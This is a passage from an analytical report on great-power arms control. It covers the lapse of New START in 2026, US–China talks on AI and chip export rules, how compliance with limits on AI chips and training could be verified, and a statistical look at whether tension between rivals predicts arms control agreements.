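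The sentence about nuclear war was not new either. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on it in 1985, and the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five have also held regular nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results. On the scale of coordination, Shenzhen was a promise of the lowest step. The most hopeful sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

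Judging by how the leaders behaved, relations in November 2026 were better than at any time since Russia invaded Ukraine, but their forces and disputes had changed much less. China was still adding warheads, and the United States had accused it of resuming nuclear tests. Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan or risk major setbacks. Russia was still fighting Ukraine. The American government was also divided. In February, DiNanno had called Russia's lead in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", and Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the summit a betrayal.

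Trump's friendships with the other two leaders did not end the rivalry. They lowered tension in one respect, since leaders on good terms can talk in a crisis, as his predecessors often could not. But a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate and would have to outlast the three men who signed it. Gorbachev and Reagan also got on well, but the INF Treaty was possible because Gorbachev gave up missiles his generals wanted to keep. None of the three leaders at Shenzhen offered to give up anything.

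The end of New START in 2026 is better described as an ordinary case of rivals failing to agree than as a failure of coordination between powers on good terms. Judged by what the leaders said about each other, it resembles the end of the ABM Treaty in 2002. But the war in Ukraine, the dispute over Taiwan and the growth of China's arsenal are stronger evidence of how tense relations were. In 2002 neither Washington nor Moscow was preparing its forces mainly with the other in mind, whereas in 2026 Washington, Moscow and Beijing were all building new nuclear weapons to use against one another if they had to.

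## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023–2026

At their California summit in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese technology, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

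Biden and Xi got further on one narrow point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported in nearly the same words that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this promise alone in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so most of the movement was on the Chinese side. The shared statement is a rule of conduct and so counts as a risk-reduction measure, but a weak one, because neither country gave anything up and no outsider could tell whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

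Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine for the relationship. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

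Some Chinese commentators took the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness, believing Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI (Asia Times, 2026). Weisiger described the same problem in nuclear bargaining, where a government that looks eager invites its rival to ask for more.

### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

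The two announcements gave the dialogue different names. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed on the name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

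Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The 1963 U.S.–Soviet hotline didn't need such definitions, because its purpose was to let two leaders exchange messages quickly. But an AI incident may begin inside a private company, and the government may learn of it late or not want to admit it. Without an agreed definition, each government can decide that its own accidents don't count.

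Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

In mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that communication on AI incidents still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Direct contact between officials who know each other may provide some of that habit, but only while those officials keep their jobs.

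### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the next meeting to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way declaration with Vladimir Putin. Xi said that China and the United States should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in the city that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also said "we have to watch it". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules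 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the bilateral meeting mentions no particular safety mechanism.

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account refers to human control of AI in general and does not mention limits on military systems.

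Even if Bessent reported the conversation accurately, an oral understanding that one side describes on television is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. If one approval were enough, an army could obey the rule and still leave nearly every decision about targets to software.

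Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Protested against American restrictions | Talks |
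| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Weak risk-reduction measure |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | Talks, plus a risk-reduction measure that was not yet working in mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved; "joint guardrails" to follow | Coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control | Talks, plus an unwritten rule of conduct |

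Nothing in the table limits what either country may build. Military talks between the two countries have also moved slowly. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported in November that the two sides were still working on the text, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

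### Chip rules in the same week

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its controls on AI chips. Earlier rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

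The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies from China and some other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies, and it was expected to take effect on the day Trump met Xi.

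The effect could be large. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the rule. The institute expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Bessent's own department, the Treasury, wrote and directed the rule with the National Security Council. The Treasury was thus negotiating with China over shared AI risks while also working to limit its access to computing power. Bessent saw no conflict in this. He said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous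 Chinese models, and that human control of military action had "nothing to do with competition". The same week, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

China reacted more mildly to the chip rule than to arms sales in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks. Its commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and on 24 November the ministry extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American chip and weapons makers need. The Straits Times suggests that Xi wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Beijing had also conceded very little in the AI talks, so breaking them off would not have hurt Washington much.

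The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged. The chip rules support that judgement. They also show how tension differs from rivalry, since the leaders were friendlier in November 2026 than they had been in years while the contest over computing power was getting harsher. Trump described the stakes as "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. A government that believes this has equally strong reasons to talk about accidents and to refuse limits.

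### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They point to how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

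Both features affect inspections. If a weapons plant looks like an ordinary factory, inspectors must look closely to tell them apart. If the technology is spread through the economy and the armed forces, inspectors who look closely will also see commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated therefore needs the most intrusive inspections, and those inspections also reveal the most secrets. This argument extends Coe and Vaynman's account of how much openness an agreement can bear. Vaynman and Volpe test it on a new data set of modern weapons technologies, and the results support it.

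Past negotiations supply an example for each combination.

| | Concentrated in a few places | Spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Missile silos: the superpowers capped them in 1972 and counted them by satellite | Tanks and artillery: European states capped them in 1990, with inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Uranium centrifuges: Iran accepted limits in 2015, with very intrusive inspections | Biological agents: the United States rejected an inspection system in 2001 |

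Chemical weapons are an awkward case for the theory. Many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, and most countries have chemical plants, yet the great powers accepted intrusive inspections in the 1993 convention. They probably did so partly because inspectors can find a large arsenal even if they would struggle to judge every plant that might have contributed to it. How well a technology fits the theory therefore depends on which stage of production inspectors examine, and AI has at least three such stages.

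### Chips, training runs and weights

AI chips are the easiest of the three to monitor. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that satellites can see. But the same chip can train a model for a hospital or an army, and data centres serve thousands of customers at once. The American rule therefore mostly sorts customers by where their parent company has its headquarters, which is far easier to establish than what a rented chip is computing. It does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

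Training runs, in which chips adjust a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, are harder, but a large run leaves physical traces. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a real run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, lasts 100 days, and uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100 chips needed | Power needed |
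|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A country could hide the smallest run in the table with little effort but would have trouble hiding the largest. On the same assumptions, the 750 chips in the American rule could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, about a quarter of the smallest run, so the rule applies to amounts of computing far smaller than the biggest training projects use.

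Satellite images can show a data center but not what its chips are doing. A model trained to write software may also be good at finding weaknesses in software, so even an inspector who knew everything about a training run might not be able to classify it as civilian or military.

A finished model's weights, the numbers that training has set, are the hardest to limit. A trillion weights stored at one byte each occupy one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. After 1987 the superpowers could destroy their banned missiles and know that they were gone, but nobody can prove that no copy of a file remains. An inspector with full access to the weights could copy them, so full inspection would expose what each government most wants to protect. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, an agreement on chips would have the best chance, one on training runs a poorer chance, and one limiting possession of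 weights almost none.

Limiting chips alone would repeat a weakness of SALT, which capped launchers but not warheads. If computing power were capped, developers would work harder to get more out of each operation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would give the parties a new dispute every year or two.

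### The case for the nuclear analogy

The American and Soviet governments also began with talks that failed, then moved on to measures that did not limit weapons. Seventeen years passed between the Baruch Plan and their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. The AI talks are less than three years old, so the lack of a binding limit is weak evidence that none is possible. The shared interests Schelling described also apply fairly directly to AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a war that begins with a faulty warning system or with an AI attack that each side blames on the other, and an incident channel addresses that danger without requiring trust.

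In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about governing technologies such as AI. They found that a dangerous new technology can win broad support for radical international control schemes, though much of that support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably did harm, and scientists had influence only when they understood politics. They did not claim that the plan could easily have succeeded, and they described the policymaking of those years as closer to muddling through than to grand strategy.

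The dispute that sank the plan has a close parallel in AI. In 1946 each government wanted the other to take the early risk. The United States now has an advantage in chips, and Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". A limit that froze both countries' computing power at present levels would keep China behind, as the missile freeze discussed in 1964 would have kept Moscow behind, while one that let China catch up would give away the lead that Bessent calls America's best defence. Inspections might also reveal how few good chips China had, much as Khrushchev feared inspectors would discover Soviet weakness.

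In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare successful and failed attempts to restrict weapons, both during the nuclear age and long before it. They argue that success depends on whether governments want the restriction and whether it is feasible. In deciding whether they want it, governments weigh the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. A restriction is more feasible if states are clear about what is forbidden, can check one another's compliance, and need few others to join. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is not feasible but that agreements on particular uses may be possible.

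The promise of human control over nuclear launches meets these standards quite well. Neither military gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, the idea horrifies almost everyone, and the rule is simple to state, although nobody can verify it. Bessent's broader rule meets them less well. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies, so it could lose an advantage by keeping people involved in every major operation. The phrase "major military operation" is also much less clear than "use of nuclear weapons".

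### The case against

The strongest evidence against the analogy is that the first binding nuclear limits, in 1963 and 1972, covered only what each side could check from outside. A training run, unlike a nuclear test, releases no debris that a distant aircraft can collect. Satellites and other national technical means may show little more than that a rival has a large data centre. Even the first serious limits on AI might therefore need the kind of on-site inspection that the superpowers accepted only in the 1980s.

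The nuclear analogy is also weaker on motives. Nuclear weapons were useful mainly as threats, and each superpower soon had enough to destroy the other, so an extra thousand added fairly little. Being ahead in AI may keep bringing advantages in business and science as well as in war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that would increase the gain from cheating, so a deal would need a higher chance of detecting it, even though the means of detection are poorer. But if Washington and Beijing came to think that an uncontrolled system could harm its owner as much as its enemy, they would see less to gain from racing. Liao observes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

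Private companies, not governments, train most of the leading models. Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests by giving an order, but an American president who agreed to limit AI would have to impose that limit on companies that would lose money as a result, and would probably need help from Congress. China's government has more power over its companies, and American senators would cite this as a reason to doubt that both sides had accepted the same restraint.

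Some technical researchers have tried to answer the objection about verification. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights they hold in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would track who owned the chips so that nobody could gather a large number in secret.

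Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a country declares a million of them and secretly uses 29,000 for a forbidden run, or 2.9 per cent. If inspectors check the records of 100 chips at random, their chance of finding at least one from the run is

1 − (1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 0.95

which is the formula for inspecting missiles under New START. It works because a large run must use a large share of the chips. It fails if the forbidden run uses chips that the country never declared. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power. Seven per cent of a million is 70,000, more than twice what the run needs. Tracking the chips therefore matters at least as much as reading their records, and the longer governments wait to start, the more untracked chips there will be.

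*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six fairly independent ways to check compliance with rules on large AI projects. They include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. States that used several at once would not have to rely on any single one. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a government trying hard to cheat. The attraction, as with the sensor at the Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty, is that a device would confirm that a run was within the rules and tell inspectors nothing else. Nobody has yet shown that a device can do that on a chip whose owner has a strong motive to tamper with it.

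Ben Bucknall and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), ask what the two countries could work on together before any such agreement. They judge each area of research by whether sharing it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They find research on verification and shared protocols relatively suitable. Bessent's plan to exchange ways of testing advanced models is riskier by the same criteria, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon also reveals what the test's designers know about building one.

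Joint research on verification has a nuclear precedent. The 1958 Conference of Experts met before the three governments had agreed to negotiate a test ban, and it gave the negotiators a common set of numbers to argue about. American and Chinese officials do not yet have such numbers for chips or training runs.

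## Counting the cases

The talks on AI between Washington and Beijing are too few and too recent to show how often rivals agree. The nuclear record is long enough to count, but the count depends on which agreements and failures we include and, even more, on how tense we judge relations to have been at the time of each.

### Vaynman's dataset

Vaynman has done the first of these jobs with a list of about 225 agreements since 1713. It includes any agreement that the parties wrote down with explicit rules, so it covers limits on conventional arms, bans on chemical and biological weapons, demilitarised zones and peace terms, but not Schelling's unwritten traffic rules for bombers. An earlier version, from her 2014 dissertation, covered 1816 to 2007.

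Vaynman compares pairs of states that signed an agreement with pairs that did not, because a list of agreements includes only successes and so cannot show what makes agreement likely. She also records political upheaval, either from above (a change of leader or cabinet) or from below (demonstrations, riots or strikes).

Her first test uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, which in its simplest form estimates

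ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁V + β₂X

where p is the probability that a pair signs an agreement, V is upheaval, and X stands for other influences such as the balance of power. The number e^β₁ is the odds ratio, the factor by which upheaval multiplies the odds of an agreement. With an invented odds ratio of 1.5 and a 1 per cent chance of agreement in a quiet year, upheaval would raise the chance to about 1.5 per cent. Vaynman finds that both kinds of upheaval make agreement more likely when the other influences are held constant.

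Her second test concerns how much monitoring an agreement contains. As her theory predicts, upheaval is associated with light monitoring between states that had got on well and with intrusive monitoring between fierce competitors.

These results are about upheaval. They show that hostile states sign agreements, often demanding ones, but not whether hostile pairs sign more or fewer than friendly pairs. Her definition of an adversary makes that comparison harder because it includes states with fairly good relations and similar foreign policies, on the grounds that an ally may later become an enemy. Many of the 225 agreements are therefore not between rivals in the narrower sense of competitors that leaders regard as military threats.

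Counting pairs of states also raises the question of how to weight them. The 22 signatories of the CFE Treaty form 231 pairs, but only 96 of these join a NATO member to a Warsaw Pact member. If every pair counted equally, one European treaty could outweigh dozens of American-Soviet ones. If only the 96 counted, the researcher would have to decide which states were adversaries before starting the test.

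A simple correlation could also miss the effect of relations altogether if Vaynman is right that uncertainty makes agreement more likely. If ten hostile pairs reached one agreement, ten uncertain pairs reached six, and ten friendly pairs reached one, the correlation between friendliness and agreement would be zero, even though the uncertain pairs reached six times as many agreements as either other group.

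### Measuring rivalry and tension

Researchers compile lists of strategic rivalries, such as the one Colaresi and colleagues use, by reading diplomatic histories to find when decision-makers began and stopped seeing another state as a threatening competitor. This method separates rivals from other states, but the Cold War becomes a single entry that covers both the war scare of 1983 and the Washington summit of 1987.

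Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz instead classified two states as enduring rivals if they had at least six militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) within 20 years. Anyone can repeat this count, but it misses rivals that avoid disputes because they fear each other.

Goertz, Diehl and Alexandru Balas later built a scale that also covers friendly relations. *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016) places each pair of states on one of five levels: severe rivalry (0), lesser rivalry (0.25), negative peace (0.5), warm peace (0.75) and security community (1), in which war has become unthinkable. The scale could separate 1962 from 2002, but it would be worse at separating 1962 from 1963, because relations have to change a good deal before a pair moves up a level.

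Event data can track relations month by month. Coders, or now software, record each act of one government towards another from news reports. Joshua Goldstein's 1992 scale weights each type of act, from −10 for a military attack to 8.3 for military aid, and researchers add the weights to get a monthly score. But a substantive agreement itself has a weight of 6.5, so relations appear to improve in the month when two governments sign a treaty. A researcher would have to remove all arms control events before comparing tension with arms control.

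*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which studies 22 agreements since the First World War, has a similar problem. It takes account of signatories' earlier and later conflicts when judging whether they were great-power rivals, and it scores an agreement's success partly by whether they later went to war. A later war can therefore make a pair look like rivals and their agreement look like a failure, so the scoring method itself creates some of the link between rivalry and failure that the study is meant to test.

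Its success scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, average 0.65 for the 15 agreements with a great-power rivalry and 0.77 for the seven without one. The difference is much larger within the first group, where the eight agreements that capped national forces average 0.48 and the seven that did something else, such as demilitarising an island or a strait, average 0.86. But these figures measure how well agreements lasted and leave out every negotiation that failed, so they cannot show whether rivalry prevents agreements from being reached.

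In *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, Bonin (2016) studies pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949. He divides each relationship into periods, so a long stretch without arms control counts as a case just as a treaty does. He then looks for combinations of three conditions that go with arms control: the intensity of the rivalry, the balance of forces, and the similarity of the two countries' nuclear doctrines. He argues that these conditions interact. If he is right, the same rise in hostility may help an agreement in one setting and prevent it in another, and tension alone should predict rather little.

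### Twenty-four episodes

The 24 episodes below are an illustrative sample compiled for this report, not a published dataset. In each, great powers concluded an arms control agreement, failed to conclude one, or lost one they had. The last column gives the main evidence for how tense relations were judged to be, taken as far as possible from outside the arms talks.

| Tension and outcome | Episode | Relations at the time |
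|---|---|---|
| High, agreement | Hotline, June 1963 | Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| High, agreement | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | The same |
| High, agreement | NPT, July 1968 | American war in Vietnam at its height |
| High, agreement | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | North Vietnamese offensive with Soviet arms |
| High, agreement | SALT I, May 1972 | American mines in a harbour used by Soviet ships |
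| High, agreement | INF Treaty, December 1987 | Soviet war in Afghanistan against rebels armed by Washington |
| High, agreement | New START extension, February 2021 | Sanctions over Ukraine, cyber intrusion |
| High, failure | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Quarrels over Iran and Eastern Europe |
| High, failure | Open Skies proposal, 1955 | American nuclear threats against China, a Soviet ally |
| High, failure | End of the testing moratorium, 1961 | Berlin crisis |
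| High, failure | SALT talks called off, 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| High, failure | SALT II, 1979–80 | Invasion of Afghanistan |
| High, failure | Walkout from the INF talks, 1983 | Soviet fighter shot down an airliner |
| High, failure | End of the INF Treaty, 2019 | Fighting in eastern Ukraine, sanctions |
| High, failure | End of New START, 2026 | Full-scale war in Ukraine |
| Low, agreement | CFE Treaty, 1990 | Germany reunited with Soviet consent |
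| Low, agreement | START I, 1991 | Soviet votes at the UN against Iraq |
| Low, agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | American money for dismantling Russian missiles |
| Low, agreement | Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Russian help after the attacks of September 2001 |
| Low, agreement | New START, 2010 | The "reset" |
| Low, failure | Test ban treaty in the Senate, 1999 | Strained by Kosovo, but neither side expected an attack |
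| Low, failure | Biological inspection protocol, 2001 | Friendly first meeting of Bush and Putin |
| Low, failure | ABM Treaty withdrawal, 2001 | Russian help after the attacks of September 2001 |
| Low, failure | START II, abandoned 2002 | Moscow Treaty signed three weeks earlier |

The powers reached agreement in seven of the 15 tense episodes, or 47 per cent, and in five of the nine calm ones, or 56 per cent. The phi coefficient summarises a table of this kind in one number. Call the four counts a (tense, agreement), b (tense, failure), c (calm, agreement) and d (calm, failure). Then

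φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The result runs from −1, if every calm episode produced an agreement and no tense one did, to 1 for the reverse. Here it is

φ = (7 × 4 − 8 × 5) / √(15 × 9 × 12 × 12) = −12/139.4 ≈ −0.09

With 12 agreements among 24 episodes, this correlation is as close to zero as possible, because exactly zero would require 7.5 agreements in the tense group.

### What recoding does

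Many historians would object to the first column, arguing that the hotline and the test ban came out of the thaw of 1963, that the leaders signed SALT I during détente, and that Reagan and Gorbachev were on good terms by December 1987. If these four agreements move to the calm group, the powers reached agreement in three of 11 tense episodes, or 27 per cent, and in nine of 13 calm ones, or 69 per cent. This reclassification alone changes the coefficient to (3 × 4 − 8 × 9)/√(11 × 13 × 12 × 12), or −0.42.

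That recoding is also slightly inconsistent. If May 1972 counts as a thaw, so does April 1972, when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and the Geneva summit of July 1955 fits that label at least as well. Recoding those two episodes too gives −0.43, because the first was an agreement and the second a failure.

The coefficient instead turns slightly positive if two powers count as tense whenever one is arming the other's enemies in a war. The United States kept arming the Afghan rebels until late 1991, while Moscow armed the government they were fighting, so this rule puts CFE and START I in the tense group.

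| Coding of tension | Agreement in tense episodes | Agreement in calm episodes | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table of episodes | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | −0.09 |
| Hotline, test ban, SALT I and INF as thaws | 3 of 11 (27%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | −0.42 |
| The same, with the Biological Weapons Convention and Open Skies as thaws | 2 of 9 (22%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | −0.43 |
| First coding, with CFE and START I as tense | 9 of 17 (53%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | +0.09 |

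The result depends on whether each period is coded as tense or calm, because the disputed cases are nearly all agreements. Few people would call 1961 or 1983 calm, so most of the failures coded as tense would stay that way. The agreements of 1963, 1972 and 1987 came when the powers were still fighting or arming against each other in some places and getting on better in others, so a coder has to choose which matters more. A coder who also counts the treaty as a sign of a thaw will always find a strong negative correlation between tension and agreement.

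Part of the difficulty is that the codings measure different things. The first records whether the powers were in serious conflict anywhere, and the second records whether relations were improving. Both are reasonable, but the second is the better choice for someone who believes that the direction of relations matters more than their level. It shows that agreements tend to come when tension is falling. Even under that coding, agreement occurs in about a quarter of the tense episodes, and nearly a third of the calm ones end in failure.

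The sample is too small for the counts alone to settle the matter. If the 12 agreements were assigned at random among the 24 episodes, a gap as wide as the one behind −0.42 would appear in one direction or the other about one time in ten. That calculation assumes the episodes are independent, which they are not.

### Faults in the sample

The 24 episodes belong to only ten lines of negotiation. Ten of the episodes, from the cancelled talks of 1968 to the end of New START, are steps in one long negotiation over long-range weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Three more concern the same intermediate-range missiles. The four failures in calm years all culminated between October 1999 and June 2002, when Republicans controlled the Senate, the White House or both, and Russia dropped START II because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. These four failures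 may amount to little more than one piece of evidence about American politics in those years.

The even split between 12 agreements and 12 failures results from how the cases were selected, so it does not show how often negotiations succeed. The sample omits the treaties on Antarctica (1959), outer space (1967) and the seabed (1971), and the agreement on incidents at sea (1972). Adding them to the tense group would raise its rate of agreement to 11 in 19, or 58 per cent, slightly above the calm group's 56 per cent. A better sample would start from a list compiled for another purpose. One possible starting point is the dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which lists arms control agreements proposed since 1945 with their dates of signature and entry into force. It includes failed proposals as well as successful ones.

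Even that list would leave out talks that never began. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the American-Soviet nuclear competition with the nineteenth-century naval competition between Britain and France, which went on for decades without any arms diplomacy. It considers whether the difference came from how the rivals compared their forces, how much they knew about each other, or how closely they tied the arms competition to their wider relations. Only the last explained much. Britain and France treated their naval race as largely separate from the rest of their diplomacy, while Washington and Moscow treated the nuclear competition as central to theirs.

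The article acknowledges that two cases cannot establish a general law, but its conclusion is in tension with the history of linkage. When Johnson, Carter and Xi linked arms talks to other disputes, the talks stopped. The article suggests that such links lead rivals to negotiate in the first place, since a government that wants better relations can use arms talks to get them. Both could be true at different stages.

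Rivals who never talk would count as tense failures. The United States and China held almost no official talks on limiting nuclear weapons for decades, and Bonin points out that Russia and China have done little more. Adding ten such cases to the first coding would mean that agreement occurred in seven of 25 tense episodes, or 28 per cent, and φ would fall to −0.25. But friendly powers also let decades pass without negotiating, usually because they see no need to. Adding ten of these calm cases too would lower the calm rate to five in 19, or 26 per cent, and raise φ to +0.02. Whether the powers in those calm cases failed to coordinate or simply had nothing to coordinate depends on definitions, which no dataset can settle.

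### Agreements that ask little

A count of agreements gives a hotline the same weight as a treaty that destroyed 2,692 missiles. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, and that most violations come from unclear terms or lack of capacity. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states keep their treaties because the treaties require so little of them, an objection that applies to any count of agreements. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would have done anyway. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter it. Governments that cannot arrange such punishment sign shallow agreements and comply with them.

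They thought cooperation was especially hard in security. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* quotes their remark that what states gain from cooperating over many years may "pale before" what they could win or lose in a war.

The objection seriously weakens the count. Five of the 12 agreements in the sample required very little of the great powers: the hotline, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention (for the United States), the extension of New START, and the Moscow Treaty. The powers made four of these five when tension was high. Without the five, the first coding gives agreement in three of 11 tense episodes (27 per cent) and four of eight calm ones (50 per cent), with φ at −0.23. The second coding places the test ban, SALT I, INF and the failure of Open Skies in thaws. On that coding, none of the seven remaining tense episodes produced an agreement, compared with seven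 of the 12 calm ones, and φ is −0.58.

So the claim that very hostile powers can accept real limits on their own weapons depends on counting at least one of the test ban, SALT I and INF as a product of tense years. SALT I is the best candidate, since the United States was bombing and mining a Soviet ally at the time. Both sides also gave up the option of a national missile defence in the ABM Treaty.

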